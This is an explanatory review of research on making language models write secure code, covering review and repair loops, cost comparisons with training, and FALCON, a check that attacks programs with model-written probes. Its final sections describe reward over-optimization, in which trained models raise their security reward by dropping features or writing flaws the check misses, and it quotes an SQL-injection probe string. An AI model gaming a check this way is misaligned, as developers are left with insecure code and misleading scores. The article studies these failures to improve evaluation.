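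A simple review provides much of the benefit. With GPT-4o on CWEval, adding only the reviewer raised the secure-pass rate from 50.4% to 62.2%, more than half of MACGEN's total improvement. Kabanov also found that a security review after the code was written worked much better than a reminder.

Some of the remaining failures show the limits of checking code by reading it. Some programs called library functions that don't exist, which running the code would have exposed immediately. Others used cryptographic functions without accounting for the fact that they overwrite their input. In some log-injection tasks, the advisor ended the workflow early without considering line breaks. Of the programs that left the workflow early, 2 of 30 with GPT-4o and 3 of 13 with GPT-4o-mini worked but were insecure. Other failures come more from the benchmark. For example, one task rejects the password-hashing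 function bcrypt, which is still safe, because its tests expect a different one.

### Do several models beat one?

MACGEN and AutoSafeCoder give one model several roles. Sabir, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Teaming-Up LLMs Improve Secure Code Generation?*, combined different models instead. They compared ten pipelines built mainly from CodeLlama-7B, Mistral-7B, a Llama 3 model and GPT-3.5, with GPT-4o making some of the repairs. The tasks, in C and Python, came from two sets called SecLLMEval and SecLLMHolmes. The table shows how often CodeQL judged the final program secure. The baseline is calculated from the gains that Sabir and colleagues report:

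| Pipeline | SecLLMEval | SecLLMHolmes |
|---|---|---|
| Single-model baseline | 48.2% | 78.8% |
| CodeLlama-7B, the best of the four alone | 60.7% | 88.7% |
| Models vote on whether code is vulnerable | 57.1% | 79.2% |
| Models debate | 68.8% | 78.3% |
| Models verify each other's code | 70.5% | 79.2% |
| Several models write, CodeQL selects | 79.5% | 98.1% |
| The same, with several models repairing flagged code | 95.5% | 94.3% |
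| CodeQL combined with verification by other models | 97.3% | 99.1% |

Without CodeQL, teams did worse on SecLLMHolmes than CodeLlama did alone, probably because these models were bad at finding flaws. When asked to detect vulnerabilities, they had F1 scores of about 35% at best and named the exact CWE no more than 29% of the time. But they correctly repaired about 70% of the flaws that CodeQL had flagged. An outside tool can help a model fix problems that it would not have found.

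Sabir and colleagues did not check whether the programs worked. The scores near 100% are also much less impressive than they look, because CodeQL both selects the programs and grades them. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) warns of a similar problem with hidden tests. If they decide when a loop stops, they have leaked into the workflow and can't evaluate it fairly.

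The advantage of using a team of models is uncertain even when measured with CodeQL. On SecLLMEval, the larger open model GPT-OSS with CodeQL and repair left 2.7% of programs insecure, compared with 3.6% for the combined pipeline with three small models. On SecLLMHolmes, the small models did far better, leaving 1.9% insecure compared with 27.4% for GPT-OSS.

### Looking up the right advice

A trained model's security knowledge dates from its training, but a workflow can use a list updated since then. Finding the relevant entry is difficult because, for example, a request for a logging function doesn't mention log injection.

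*Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026) describes SecGent, a workflow that searches 944 entries from MITRE's CWE list for weaknesses relevant to a coding task. Searching with the task description alone put the target CWE among the top five results for only 47% of CWEval's tasks. SecGent also has a model write a hypothetical insecure solution, adds that text to the search, and has the model rank the results. This raised the figure to 89%.

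SecGent also has the model write one functional test and one attack test before any code exists, and these tests stay fixed. The model can make up to two repairs, and SecGent keeps a repair only if it passes a test that the previous version failed and fails none that the previous version passed.

With Claude Sonnet 5.5, SecGent raised the secure-pass rate on all of CWEval from 81.2% to 92.1%. Sonnet 5.5 alone scored higher than Sonnet 3.7 did with SCGAgent, although SCGAgent's figure covers only the C tasks. SecGent reached 89.4% without any repairs, so most of the gain came before the tests had any effect. A coding agent paired with a reviewing agent, with no security advice, reached 87.9%.

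Al Mamun and Uddin also compared SecGent with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, which can run the code it writes. On 48 tasks with Sonnet 5.5, SecGent had a secure-pass rate of 93.3%, and Claude Code had a rate of 87.9% when the prompt asked for security. Asking for security made Claude Code's programs more secure, but its pass rate fell from 94.2% to 88.8%.

Retrieved advice can also make results worse. CodeGuarder, a method that adds examples of past vulnerabilities and their patches to the prompt, lowered Sonnet 5.5's secure-pass rate on CWEval to 69.6%. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) gave a model security requirements from a structured collection as it worked on BaxBench's 28 scenarios. The number of programs that were both working and secure rose from 17 to 23 when the model answered directly, and from 16 to 20 when it worked as an agent with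 the Python framework FastAPI. With another framework, Flask, it fell from 18 to 15. These are single runs, so chance could explain some of the differences.

### When a repair breaks the program

Across five models, SecGent kept 291 repairs that had improved scores on its own tests. On CWEval's tests, which SecGent had no access to, 71 of these repairs turned a failing program into one that was both working and secure, while 11 turned a working, secure program into a failing one. In 66 of the 71 successes, the original program had not worked, so these repairs mainly fixed functionality.

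Most of the damage came from wrong or incomplete tests. One task asks for a function that returns a directory's contents using the command `ls -l`. Gemma 4's first program was correct, but the generated test required the list to include the directory's own name, which `ls -l` doesn't print. The model then added an invented line with the name, and SecGent kept this version because it passed both generated tests. In another task, repaired programs began rejecting every web header containing a space, including valid values such as `gzip, deflate`. They still passed the functional test, which tried only `en-US`.

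SCGAgent could have discarded the faulty directory test, because it lets the model decide that a failed test is wrong. But this also lets the model discard a correct test that its code fails. SecGent prevents this by keeping its tests fixed, although the code must then pass any faulty tests too.

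## What repair loops cost per program and when training is cheaper

Papers on workflows such as SCGAgent often don't report the cost of the extra model calls. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) measures it for several methods, most of which feed a static analyzer's warnings back to the model. We can use its token counts to estimate how many programs a developer must generate before a one-time training run becomes cheaper than a repair loop.

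### Warnings during generation or after it

Lunghi and colleagues proposed two methods that interrupt the model while it is writing. The first, Steering, runs Semgrep after each line. If Semgrep flagged the line that runs a joined SQL query, Steering would delete that line and everything after it, add the warning and a recommended fix to the user's message, and let the model continue. If the same warning came back, the model would start writing the program over, because the cause may be an earlier decision, such as joining the string one line up. Steering allows five interruptions per program. The second method, Comment, goes back to the start of the current block of code and inserts the warning there as a comment, without a recommended fix.

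Repair loops start after the model has finished the program. In FDSP, the model reads a report from the analyzer Bandit, proposes several fixes and tries each one until Bandit reports no problems. In Self-Refine, the model criticizes and rewrites its own program without an analyzer. Lunghi and colleagues also ran PromSec and limited every method to five rounds.

The experiments used three models (Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, Qwen2.5-72B and the much larger DeepSeek-V4.1-flash) and three sets of Python tasks. RiskyPy, with 73 tasks, suits analyzers best, because its makers kept a task only if Bandit or Semgrep flagged a strong model's solution. It has no exploit tests, so GPT-5.1 judged whether each program worked and whether it was secure. SecEvalPlus has 140 tasks with functional and security tests, and BaxBench supplied 84 single-file web back ends.

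The table shows the results for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash on RiskyPy. An ordinary program took 445 output tokens and 2.0 seconds. The last column, calculated from the published figures, gives each method's extra tokens per extra program that both worked and was secure.

| Method | Pass rate | Secure-pass rate | Output tokens | Time | Extra tokens per additional working, secure program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
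| No added steps | 96.3% | 52.5% | 1× | 1× | |
| Steering | 82.2% | 64.4% | 1.7× | 9.6× | 2,600 |
| Comment | 81.3% | 45.7% | 1.9× | 5.4× | no gain |
| FDSP | 77.6% | 66.2% | 9.8× | 8.0× | 29,000 |
| Self-Refine | 89.5% | 63.5% | 18.3× | 18.0× | 70,000 |
| PromSec | 77.6% | 44.7% | 24.1× | 23.3× | no gain |

FDSP beat Steering by about one task out of 73 and used almost six times as many tokens. Self-Refine did nearly as well as both without an analyzer, so the analyzer's warnings may account for little of the gain. All the methods also broke programs. With Steering, 14 fewer programs in every hundred worked.

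Steering did much better than Comment, perhaps because it included recommended fixes that another model had written in advance for each Semgrep rule. Saul and colleagues similarly found that advice on what to do helped SCGAgent, but a description of the weakness did not.

No method significantly improved either Qwen model on any benchmark. On RiskyPy, Steering and FDSP each lowered Qwen2.5-72B's secure-pass rate from 34.7% to 30.6%. The models differed most on fixes that require restructuring the program. Semgrep warns about `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code, and a calculator that relies on `eval` needs a new way to read formulas. DeepSeek solved 21 of 33 such cases and broke none, while Qwen2.5-72B solved 2 of 63 and broke 23. Replacing an unsafe XML parser with a safe one is much simpler, and Qwen2.5-72B solved slightly more of those cases than it broke.

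### When warnings are missing or wrong

On SecEvalPlus, 62% to 87% of the working programs failed at least one security test, depending on the model. Semgrep and Bandit flagged at most 5.6% of these insecure programs. A repair loop that relied on these analyzers and fixed every program they flagged would therefore have left more than 94% of the insecure programs unfixed.

On BaxBench, the most common Semgrep warning was against a setting that the task required. The tests reach each server from outside its container, so the specification requires the server to listen on the address `0.0.0.0`, which accepts outside connections. Steering's prompt instructed the models to ignore any recommendation that conflicted with the task, but they removed the required setting in 79 of the 83 cases where the original program had worked.

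A server without this setting accepts connections only from its own machine, so neither the functional tests nor the attacks can reach it. With Steering, the share of DeepSeek's applications that attacks broke into fell from 32.1% to 22.2%, but the secure-pass rate also fell, from 38.9% to 28.6%. With FDSP, the secure-pass rate fell to 2.4%.

The paper's breakdown by rule understates this damage. It lists only 38 cases in which the warning about the address led to a broken program, about half of the 79. The reason appears to be the order of the categories, since a program that was secure to begin with counts as "did nothing" even if Steering then broke it.

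Lunghi and colleagues also checked whether code that satisfies the analyzers is secure. On RiskyPy, they tested four analyzer-guided methods (Steering, Comment, and FDSP with either Bandit or Semgrep) with each of the three models. The share of working programs without warnings rose significantly in all 12 combinations, by 12 to 48 percentage points. When the independent security judge assessed the code, the gain was significant in only two of the 12, Steering and FDSP with DeepSeek.

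Two experienced engineers labelled 50 of the programs and agreed with each other on only 33. The judge, GPT-5.1, agreed with each of them about 73% of the time. With a measure this noisy and 73 tasks, a modest improvement could go undetected. But the Qwen models hardly improved, since none of the four methods raised their secure-pass rate by more than half a point.

### What output tokens leave out

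The multipliers in the table count only the text that a model writes. A repair loop also makes the model read the task and the faulty program again. *Autoregressive, Yet Revisable* (2026) gives a formula for one round of repair. If the prompt has $L$ tokens, the vulnerable program $N_v$ and the repaired one $N_s$, the total is

$$(L + N_v) + (L + N_v + N_s) = 2L + 2N_v + N_s$$

compared with $L + N_s$ for writing the secure program at once. Suppose the prompt includes 10,000 tokens of project files and each version of the program has 445 tokens. One repair then raises the total from 10,445 tokens to 21,335, roughly double.

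The bill rises less than that because providers charge less for input than for output. *SecProbe* (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna at $0.20 per million input tokens, $0.02 per million for input stored from an earlier call, and $1.20 per million output tokens. At those prices, the repair adds about a third to the cost if the provider stores the project files after the first call.

Waiting time can matter more than token use. Steering used few extra tokens with DeepSeek, but running Semgrep after each line and restarting the request increased the wait from two seconds to about 19. That made it slower than FDSP on RiskyPy. A programmer waiting for a suggestion would notice the difference, but it might not matter when an agent runs overnight.

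Running fewer repair rounds could make loops cheaper. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) had models repair their failed HumanEval solutions and found that most of every model's successful repairs came in the first round. Those were ordinary bugs that failing tests exposed, so security flaws may not follow the same pattern.

### The break-even point

Let $T$ be the cost of training and $c$ the cost of one ordinary program. A repair loop multiplies the cost of each program by $m$. A trained model may write longer answers than before, which multiplies the cost by $k$. For $n$ programs, the trained model costs $T + nck$ and the loop costs $ncm$. The two are equal when

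$$n = \frac{T}{c(m - k)}$$

Beyond that number of programs, training is cheaper. If $m$ is no larger than $k$, training never catches up.

Hao Wang and colleagues put the cost of training a 32-billion-parameter model with SecPI at under $100, so $100 is a fair round figure for $T$. It covers one successful run, but not the engineers' time or any failed attempts. A value for $c$ is $0.00053, the cost of 445 output tokens at GPT-5.6-Luna's price. That price is for a different model, so it is only a plausible rate. The RiskyPy multipliers for DeepSeek can serve as $m$.

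There is little evidence on $k$, and SecPI's published results don't appear to include an average answer length. In the showcase examples, QwQ's welcome-message function grew from 7 lines to more than 30, and a function that builds a web address grew from 5 lines to 15. But the original code in these examples lacked a defence, and a function that sorts a list shouldn't need to grow.

The closest systematic figures come from prompting. *CodeAssay* (2026) gave seven models a security-focused prompt, which made their programs 2.4 to 16.8 lines longer on average. The security reasoning that SecPI teaches could lengthen an answer far more than a few extra checks would.

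Because $k$ is unknown, the table tries three values. The results are rounded.

| Compared with | $m$ | $k = 1$ | $k = 1.5$ | $k = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 1.7 | 270,000 programs | 940,000 programs | never |
| FDSP | 9.8 | 21,000 programs | 23,000 programs | 24,000 programs |
| Self-Refine | 18.3 | 11,000 programs | 11,000 programs | 11,000 programs |

The length of the trained model's answers has little effect on the comparison with FDSP or Self-Refine, but it determines whether training is cheaper than Steering. With $k$ at 1.5, a team that generates 1,000 programs a month would need almost two years to recover SecPI's cost relative to FDSP, while a service that generates a million programs a day would need about half an hour.

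The break-even points also depend heavily on $c$. If an ordinary answer from one of SecPI's reasoning models took 5,000 tokens instead of 445, every break-even point in the table would be about 11 times lower, provided the multipliers stayed the same. The multipliers might change, though, since they vary a lot between models. Self-Refine used 18.3 times the ordinary tokens with DeepSeek on RiskyPy but only 1.2 times with Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, whose secure-pass rate did not change.

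For a small team, these costs are too small to decide between a repair loop and training. FDSP adds about half a cent per program at the assumed price, or less than $5 per thousand programs. An engineer's afternoon spent setting up a training run, or fixing code the loop broke, costs far more.

The calculation also assumes that the alternative to training is a repair loop, but a longer prompt may be enough. QwQ got most of the gain from training when it was simply given the detailed prompt used for SecPI's teacher. That prompt costs nothing to prepare and probably lengthens answers about as much as training does, since it asks for the same reasoning. If so, $m$ would be close to $k$, and training might never save enough tokens to cover its cost.

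Methods that cost the same may also differ in how much they improve security. SecPI and FDSP each raised one model's secure-pass rate by about 14 points, but SecPI's gain was measured with attack inputs and FDSP's was judged by a language model. The two methods also started from different models. A fair comparison would apply both to the same model and benchmark, then compare the cost per additional working, secure program. A developer can also use both, and Hao Wang and colleagues describe workflows like SCGAgent as complementary to their training.

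### Cheaper ways to change the weights

The break-even point falls in proportion to the cost of training, and two methods from 2026 are designed to reduce this cost. In *GoodVibe*, Thang, Wu and colleagues (2026) train only the parts of a model that seem to matter most for security. They first have the model classify programs as secure or insecure. They then measure how strongly the classification error depends on the weights of each neuron (a single unit in the network) and select the 50 most influential neurons in each layer. Finally, they group similar neurons and train one shared adjustment per group on secure code, keeping all other weights fixed.

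Across six models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, GoodVibe trained an average of 1.9 million parameters, compared with 6.2 million for LoRA and 9 billion for full fine-tuning. For CodeLlama-7B, GoodVibe needed 2.4 quadrillion arithmetic operations, LoRA 8.6 quadrillion, and full fine-tuning 4.5 quadrillion.

A method that needs fewer operations can still take longer to run. Thang and colleagues also report that GoodVibe performed 1.0 trillion operations per second, LoRA 6.4 trillion and full fine-tuning 4.4 trillion. If these are averages over the whole run, GoodVibe took about 40 minutes, LoRA 22 and full fine-tuning 17. A developer who rents GPUs by the hour would then pay the most for GoodVibe, although Thang and colleagues describe its training as faster.

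The security results are also hard to interpret. GoodVibe raised the share of C++ programs rated secure from roughly a third to 87.5%, about as high as with LoRA or full fine-tuning, but a small language model with 0.6 billion parameters gave the ratings, and nobody ran functional tests on the same programs. One showcase prompt asks for a string "that will cause a buffer overflow", so a program rated secure for that prompt may not do what the user requested. GoodVibe preserves general ability fairly well, with an average loss of about 1% on four other benchmarks, though some models lost more on coding problems.

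Wang, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors*, took a different approach, called SecVecCoder. They use LPO on SVEN's 803 pairs to train two copies of a model, one to prefer the secure program in each pair and the other to prefer the vulnerable one. The change in the weights from the original model to each copy is called a task vector. SecVecCoder adds the secure vector to the original model and subtracts one and a half times the vulnerable one:

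$$W = W_{\text{base}} + (W_{\text{sec}} - W_{\text{base}}) - 1.5\,(W_{\text{vul}} - W_{\text{base}})$$

With the subtraction, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote working and secure code 96.0% of the time on the main test, compared with 80.2% with the secure vector alone and 60.0% for the original model. The gains for six small models ranged from 2.1 to 36.0 points.

The main test is close to the training data. It has only 17 tasks, which cover the same nine CWEs as SVEN's pairs, and CodeQL checks the code's security. SafeCoder also raised the secure-pass rate of all six models on this test, by 3 to 15 points, but lowered secure-pass rates in several re-tests on other benchmarks. SecVecCoder's gains might also shrink on those benchmarks. However, SecVecCoder improved all six models by 2 to 39 points on 12 tasks with CWEs outside its training data.

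Training SecVecCoder took 0.68 to 1.80 GPU-hours per model (1.29 for the 7B Qwen model), compared with 6.84 to 16.68 for SafeCoder. At an assumed $1 per GPU-hour, with the other values unchanged, SecVecCoder would become cheaper than FDSP after about 300 programs instead of 23,000.

After the vectors are combined, the model generates code as usual. Felix Wang and colleagues measured a decoding latency within 0.6% of the original model's on average, so each token takes about as long as before. But they timed the generation of only 20 tokens, which doesn't show how many tokens a full answer needs, so $k$ is unknown for SecVecCoder too.

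### A new model means new training

A developer who switches to a new model has to pay $T$ again. A task vector fits only the model it came from, because the same position in another model's weights has a different role or doesn't exist. GoodVibe's search for the important neurons also has to be repeated for each new model. The best settings differ between models too. SecVecCoder's standard strength of 1.5 gave one DeepSeek model its smallest gain, and Felix Wang and colleagues suspect a higher value would have suited it better.

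SecPI's training data is easier to reuse. Hao Wang and colleagues trained four different models on the same set, and the teacher's answers account for about half of the $100, so retraining the next model of similar size might cost around $50. Even so, a team that changes models every three months would have to generate more than 11,000 programs in that time for SecPI to be cheaper than FDSP. A repair loop usually needs only a new model name in its settings, but the team would have to test it again, because Lunghi and colleagues' results show that a loop that helps one model can harm another.

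### Who can train the model

Many developers never make this calculation because they use a closed model. In *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, a survey of AI-assisted programming, Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026) point out that makers of such models usually withhold both the weights and the internal scores needed by methods that steer the choice of each token.

The restriction affects some training methods more than others. GoodVibe and SecVecCoder edit the weights directly, so they need an open model or cooperation from the model's maker. SecPI needs only tasks and worked answers, so a customer could in principle run it through a hosted fine-tuning service that accepts reasoning as training data. Steering needs slightly more access than other workflows, because the service has to let the developer stop the model and resume from partial code.

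The maker of a closed model is best placed to train it, since it has the weights and its model generates enough code to recover the cost of even an expensive training run quickly. Its customers can only add steps around the model or switch to an open one. Switching in order to use SecPI could leave them worse off, since QwQ reached 62.2% on CWEval after training, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 81.2% in Al Mamun and Uddin's tests without any added steps.

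## FALCON: one security check used both for training and for repair

Training and repair can use the same kind of security check. REAL rewards a model during training when a static analyzer finds no flaws, while FDSP sends an analyzer's warnings to an already trained model to repair its code. A poor check could therefore make either approach less effective. In October 2026, Le and colleagues introduced a check called FALCON and used it both as a training reward and in a repair loop. They compared it with other checks and measured the results with held-out tests, which none of the checks could use.

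### How FALCON attacks a program

FALCON runs attacks as an exploit test does, but a language model writes them. It works in four steps:

1. An attacker model reads the task description and the new code. For each function, method or class that the code changes, it writes 5 to 10 probes, which are short scripts that call the code with a hostile input. Its prompt forbids it to predict the correct output or say whether the code is secure.
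2. FALCON rejects probes that fake a successful attack.
3. It runs the others in a sandbox and records a trace of what happens, including return values, errors and database queries. It intercepts network calls and system commands, so these never take effect.
4. A verifier judges each trace. Crashes from memory errors count as insecure. Otherwise, 21 hand-written rules look for signs of a successful attack, and a further set of rules clears traces with nothing suspicious in them. A language model judges only the unclear cases, without seeing the code.

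For the user lookup, a probe might submit `' OR '1'='1` as the name. If the program builds the query by joining strings, the trace shows this text inside the SQL command, and a rule reports an injection. If the program uses a parameterized query, the trace shows the text as a separate value, and the program passes the probe.

A faked probe might define its own insecure lookup function and attack that instead of the program, or open a secret file itself and then report a leak. FALCON looks for such tricks in the probe's script before running it. After the run, it checks that the probe called the program and that the program caused the recorded events. In tests on SusVibes, it rejected 2% of 24,515 probes before running them and another 9% afterwards.

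The ban on predictions makes the attacker's job easier, because FALCON's attacker only has to supply the odd name. To write a complete test for the user lookup, a model would also have to specify whether that name should produce an empty list, an error or nothing at all. A secure program that raised an error would then fail a test that expected an empty list.

### Judging traces instead of code

Le and colleagues tested the verifier on code from three GPT-5 models. They used CWEval's own attack inputs, for which the benchmark supplies the correct verdicts.

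| Method | Insecure cases caught | Secure cases wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON's verifier, rules only | 97.4% | 2.3% |
| FALCON's verifier, with GPT-5.2 for unclear cases | 99.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.2 reading every trace | 99.8% | 23.9% |
| GPT-5.2 reading the code | 72.0% | 50.4% |
| CodeQL | 33.6% | 18.0% |

GPT-5.2 was much better at judging what a program had done than at predicting from the code what the program might do. When it read the code, it flagged half of the secure cases as insecure.

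The rules may suit CWEval unusually well. Le and colleagues say they wrote the 21 attack rules from MITRE's descriptions of each weakness, without tuning them to any benchmark. But some of the rules for clearing a trace are oddly specific. One accepts a program if AES encryption succeeds while the outdated DES method fails, which suggests that whoever wrote it had a particular task in mind.

The table also doesn't measure how well the attacker finds flaws, because CWEval supplied the inputs. In a separate test, GPT-5.4 both wrote the code and acted as the attacker. FALCON reported a flaw in 20% of the programs with one probe per task, 36% with 5 to 10 probes, and 40% with 10 to 20. Naming the correct CWE didn't help the attacker, although it had helped SCGAgent. Naming a wrong one made the attacker much less successful.

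The paper puts the verifier's cost with GPT-5.2 at $0.085 per example, compared with $1.227 for having GPT-5.2 read the code. These figures can't be for single programs, because $1.227 would imply a price of almost $800 per million tokens. They are probably totals for CWEval's 119 tasks, which would make the verifier's cost less than a tenth of a cent per program. That excludes the cost of the attacker, which has to write all the probes.

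### Four checks in the same repair loop

To compare checks for repair, Le and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini write a program for each CWEval task and revise it over five rounds, counting the first draft as round one. They ran the loop with four checks:

- FALCON, with GPT-5.4-mini also acting as the attacker and the judge of unclear traces
- CodeQL
- a language model that judged the source code
- an attacker model that wrote complete security tests, including the expected outputs

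The table shows how many more programs each check approved by the end, and how the same programs scored on CWEval's held-out tests. The secure-pass rates for the last three checks are calculated from the published results for each language.

| Check | Change in the share the check approved | Secure-pass rate, round one | Secure-pass rate, round five |
|---|---|---|---|
| FALCON | +33.3 points | 61.34% | 86.55% |
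| CodeQL | +5.0 points | 61.3% | 68.1% |
| Model judging the code | +16.0 points | 60.5% | 60.5% |
| Attacker-written tests | +11.8 points | 61.3% | 59.7% |

With FALCON, 30 more programs were both working and secure, compared with 8 more with CodeQL. With attacker-written tests, the number fell by 2, or 1.7 percentage points, even though the loop's own reports showed steady progress.

Using the model that judged source code changed many programs, but the total number that were both working and secure stayed the same. Python gained six such programs, C++ lost four and Go lost two. This fits the model's high rate of false alarms in the verifier test. If a judge flags half of the secure programs as insecure, the loop keeps rewriting code that was already fine.

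CodeQL's loop had a different weakness, because CodeQL misses most flaws and so gave the model little to repair. The progress it reported was real, and slightly smaller than the held-out gain.

Most of the gain from FALCON's repairs came in the first round, which raised the number of working, secure programs from 73 to 97. The next two rounds raised it to 100 and then 103, and the last round added nothing. A developer could therefore stop after one or two rounds and avoid much of the computation.

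On CWEval, FALCON also raised the secure-pass rate of GPT-5.4 by 25.2 points and that of the smaller GPT-5.4-nano by 24.4 points. After repair, GPT-5.4 had only one more working, secure program than GPT-5.4-mini. On SecCodeBench-V2, a benchmark of 98 tasks mostly derived from real vulnerabilities, the three models gained 22.5 to 24.0 points.

### Smaller gains in real projects

On SusVibes, where agents add features to existing projects, FALCON helped much less. Le and colleagues ran four models in three agent programs (SWE-agent, OpenCode and Claude Code). Whenever an agent tried to submit its work, FALCON attacked the changed code and returned any successful attack to the agent, up to five times. The table averages the three agent programs:

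| Model | Passed functional tests | Passed security tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 44.1% → 46.6% | 12.4% → 17.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.8% → 71.0% | 20.3% → 25.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 62.5% → 63.6% | 19.0% → 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 81.9% → 82.6% | 20.8% → 24.9% |

The security gains of 3 to 5 points amount to between 6 and 9 of the 186 tasks. Average functional scores also rose slightly for every model.

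The choice of agent program affected security more than FALCON did. Without FALCON, GPT-5.4 passed the security tests on 14.5% of tasks in Claude Code and 28.5% in OpenCode. Even with FALCON, GPT-5.4 in OpenCode passed only 32.8%, although its functional score was above 93%.

Le and colleagues don't explain why the gains shrank. One likely reason is that a flaw in a large project often depends on that project's own rules, such as which users may see a record. An attacker that receives only the task description, the changes and the code under attack may not produce the right probe, and general rules may not detect a successful attack.

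### FALCON as a training reward

For training, Le and colleagues used reinforcement learning with GRPO on two small models, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and 7B. The reward for a program $y$ was

$$r(y) = 0.5\, r_{\text{func}}(y) + 0.5\, r_{\text{sec}}(y)$$

Here $r_{\text{func}}$ is the share of unit tests that the program passes, and $r_{\text{sec}}$ is the result of the security check, which with FALCON is 0 if a crash or one of the 21 rules reveals an attack and 1 otherwise. A program that passes every unit test therefore earns 1 if FALCON detects no flaw and 0.5 if it does.

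This version of FALCON leaves out the language model that judges unclear traces, and unclear cases earn full credit. A false alarm wastes one round in a repair loop, but in training it would repeatedly penalize correct code, which could teach the model to write overly defensive programs that no longer work.

Writing new probes for every attempt would also take a lot of compute. Le and colleagues instead had Qwen3-8B write one fixed set per task, based on the untrained model's solutions. Training made 50 passes through the tasks, with eight attempts per task in each pass, so up to 400 programs for the same task were tested with the same probes. The model could have learned to defend against those particular probes, a risk the paper acknowledges.

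The comparison included REAL's analyzer and *SecCodePRM*, a learned model that scores code one block at a time. To train it, its developers compared vulnerable functions with their repaired versions and labelled the changed blocks as vulnerable. They also used labels from static analyzers. They tested SecCodePRM as a detector and as a way to choose between candidate programs. They suggested using it as a reward but did not test that.

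All the models trained on 655 tasks from SecCodePLT+, a dataset that Yao and colleagues had prepared for REAL. The benchmark's own unit and safety tests then measured the secure-pass rate on 164 other tasks. Each figure is based on three training runs:

| Security reward | Secure-pass rate, 3B | Secure-pass rate, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| REAL | 38.75% | 57.13% |
| SecCodePRM | 29.46% | 54.50% |
| REAL and SecCodePRM | 38.01% | 56.89% |
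| FALCON | 49.27% | 68.70% |
| FALCON and REAL | 57.25% | 70.87% |
| FALCON and SecCodePRM | 51.95% | 77.26% |

Adding FALCON to either of the other rewards helped at both model sizes. The best combination was FALCON with REAL at 3B and FALCON with SecCodePRM at 7B. Averaging REAL and SecCodePRM gave no improvement over REAL alone. They may make many of the same errors, because both assess a program's source code without running it and SecCodePRM was trained partly on analyzers' labels.

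The paper shows the untrained models' scores only as the starting points of its curves. Yao and colleagues measured 10.98% for both sizes on these tasks, but they used REAL's analyzer to check security, so subtracting this from the figures above would not give an exact gain. Security also accounts for only part of the improvement. The untrained 7B model passed the unit tests on 30% of tasks, and rewarding it only for passing unit tests raised the share of programs that worked and satisfied the analyzer from 11% to 29%.

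Yao and colleagues had also compared REAL's analyzer with a reward based on running safety tests, and found the opposite. With the 7B model, 61.6% of programs worked and passed the analyzer when it supplied the reward, compared with 31.7% when safety tests did. However, the same analyzer graded both versions. Le and colleagues graded with tests that run the program, which are closer to FALCON's attacks than to an analyzer's rules. Each team's check therefore did best under the grading that most resembled it. Le and colleagues' result deserves more weight, because none of the rewards they compared used the grading tests.

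### Why rewards rose while the code got worse

Rewards rose steadily for all the trained models. But at 3B, the held-out scores of the models trained with REAL or SecCodePRM eventually fell while their rewards were still rising. Le and colleagues consider this consistent with over-optimization, in which a model increases its reward by exploiting errors in how the reward measures success.

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives a formal sign of the problem. Let $\hat J$ be the average score used for training, $J$ the average result on the real task, and $\pi_t$ the model after $t$ steps. Over-optimization has probably begun when

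$$\hat J(\pi_{t+1}) > \hat J(\pi_t) \quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi_{t+1}) < J(\pi_t)$$

The same pattern occurs outside coding. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) credits Gao et al. with showing that the gap between the training score and an independent score grows predictably as optimization gets stronger. In a medical experiment in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), both scores rose until about step 240, when the independent score peaked at 31.2%. It then fell while the training score kept climbing to 72%.

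The reward formula shows how this could happen with code. These values are illustrative:

| Version of the user lookup | Unit tests passed | Check finds a flaw | Reward | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure, but wrongly flagged | 100% | yes | 0.5 | yes |
| Difficult feature removed | 80% | no | 0.9 | no |
| Joined string in a form the check misses | 100% | no | 1.0 | no |
| Parameterized query | 100% | no | 1.0 | yes |

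If training moves the model from the first version to the second, the reward rises by 0.4 but a good program is lost. REAL's analyzer may be prone to such errors, because Yao and colleagues designed it to catch as many flaws as possible, even at the risk of more false alarms. When they trained the 3B model on the analyzer's results alone, the share of programs that passed it rose from 34% to 90%, while the share that worked fell from 28% to 16%. The unit tests in the full reward limit this effect but don't remove it, since a program can lose one feature and still get most of the functional reward.

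The third version is a problem even if the check never raises a false alarm. It can't be distinguished from the parameterized query during training, so the model may learn whichever is easier to write. The 7B model probably finds real repairs more often than the 3B model and gains less from shortcuts, which would explain why the decline was clearest at 3B. Le and colleagues don't report which kinds of programs caused the decline.

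SecCodePRM's results also show that a good detector can be a poor reward. It correctly classified 97% of functions in a test with pairs of vulnerable and repaired code from PrimeVul, but of the three checks used alone as rewards, it led to the lowest held-out scores. PrimeVul contains C and C++ code, while the training tasks here were in Python, so some of what SecCodePRM had learned may not have transferred. The test also includes only programs written by people, and the detector may do worse on those a model writes during training.

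### The same dependence in training and repair

Wahi argues that over-optimization can arise whether a system changes a model's weights, selects among its outputs or revises its prompt. Wahi's paper contains no new experiments with models, but FALCON's results support the general point. The repair loop in which a model judged source code showed a 16-point improvement that did not appear on the held-out tests, even though the loop didn't change the weights. Developers therefore can't avoid the effects of a bad check by using a repair loop instead of training the model.

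A check can also be inaccurate without being misleading. As Wahi points out, a score that is wrong by the same amount for every program still ranks them correctly. CodeQL missed most flaws in the repair experiment, but the loop that used it still made modest, real progress. An inaccurate check becomes misleading when the model can easily produce programs that the check wrongly approves.

FALCON did best in both training and repair, but the two sets of experiments differed too much to show which approach works better. The repair experiments used GPT-5.4 models that already wrote working, secure code for more than half of CWEval's tasks. The training experiments used much smaller models on SecCodePLT+, where their scores before training were far lower. The check also differed, because only the repair loop used a language model to settle unclear cases.

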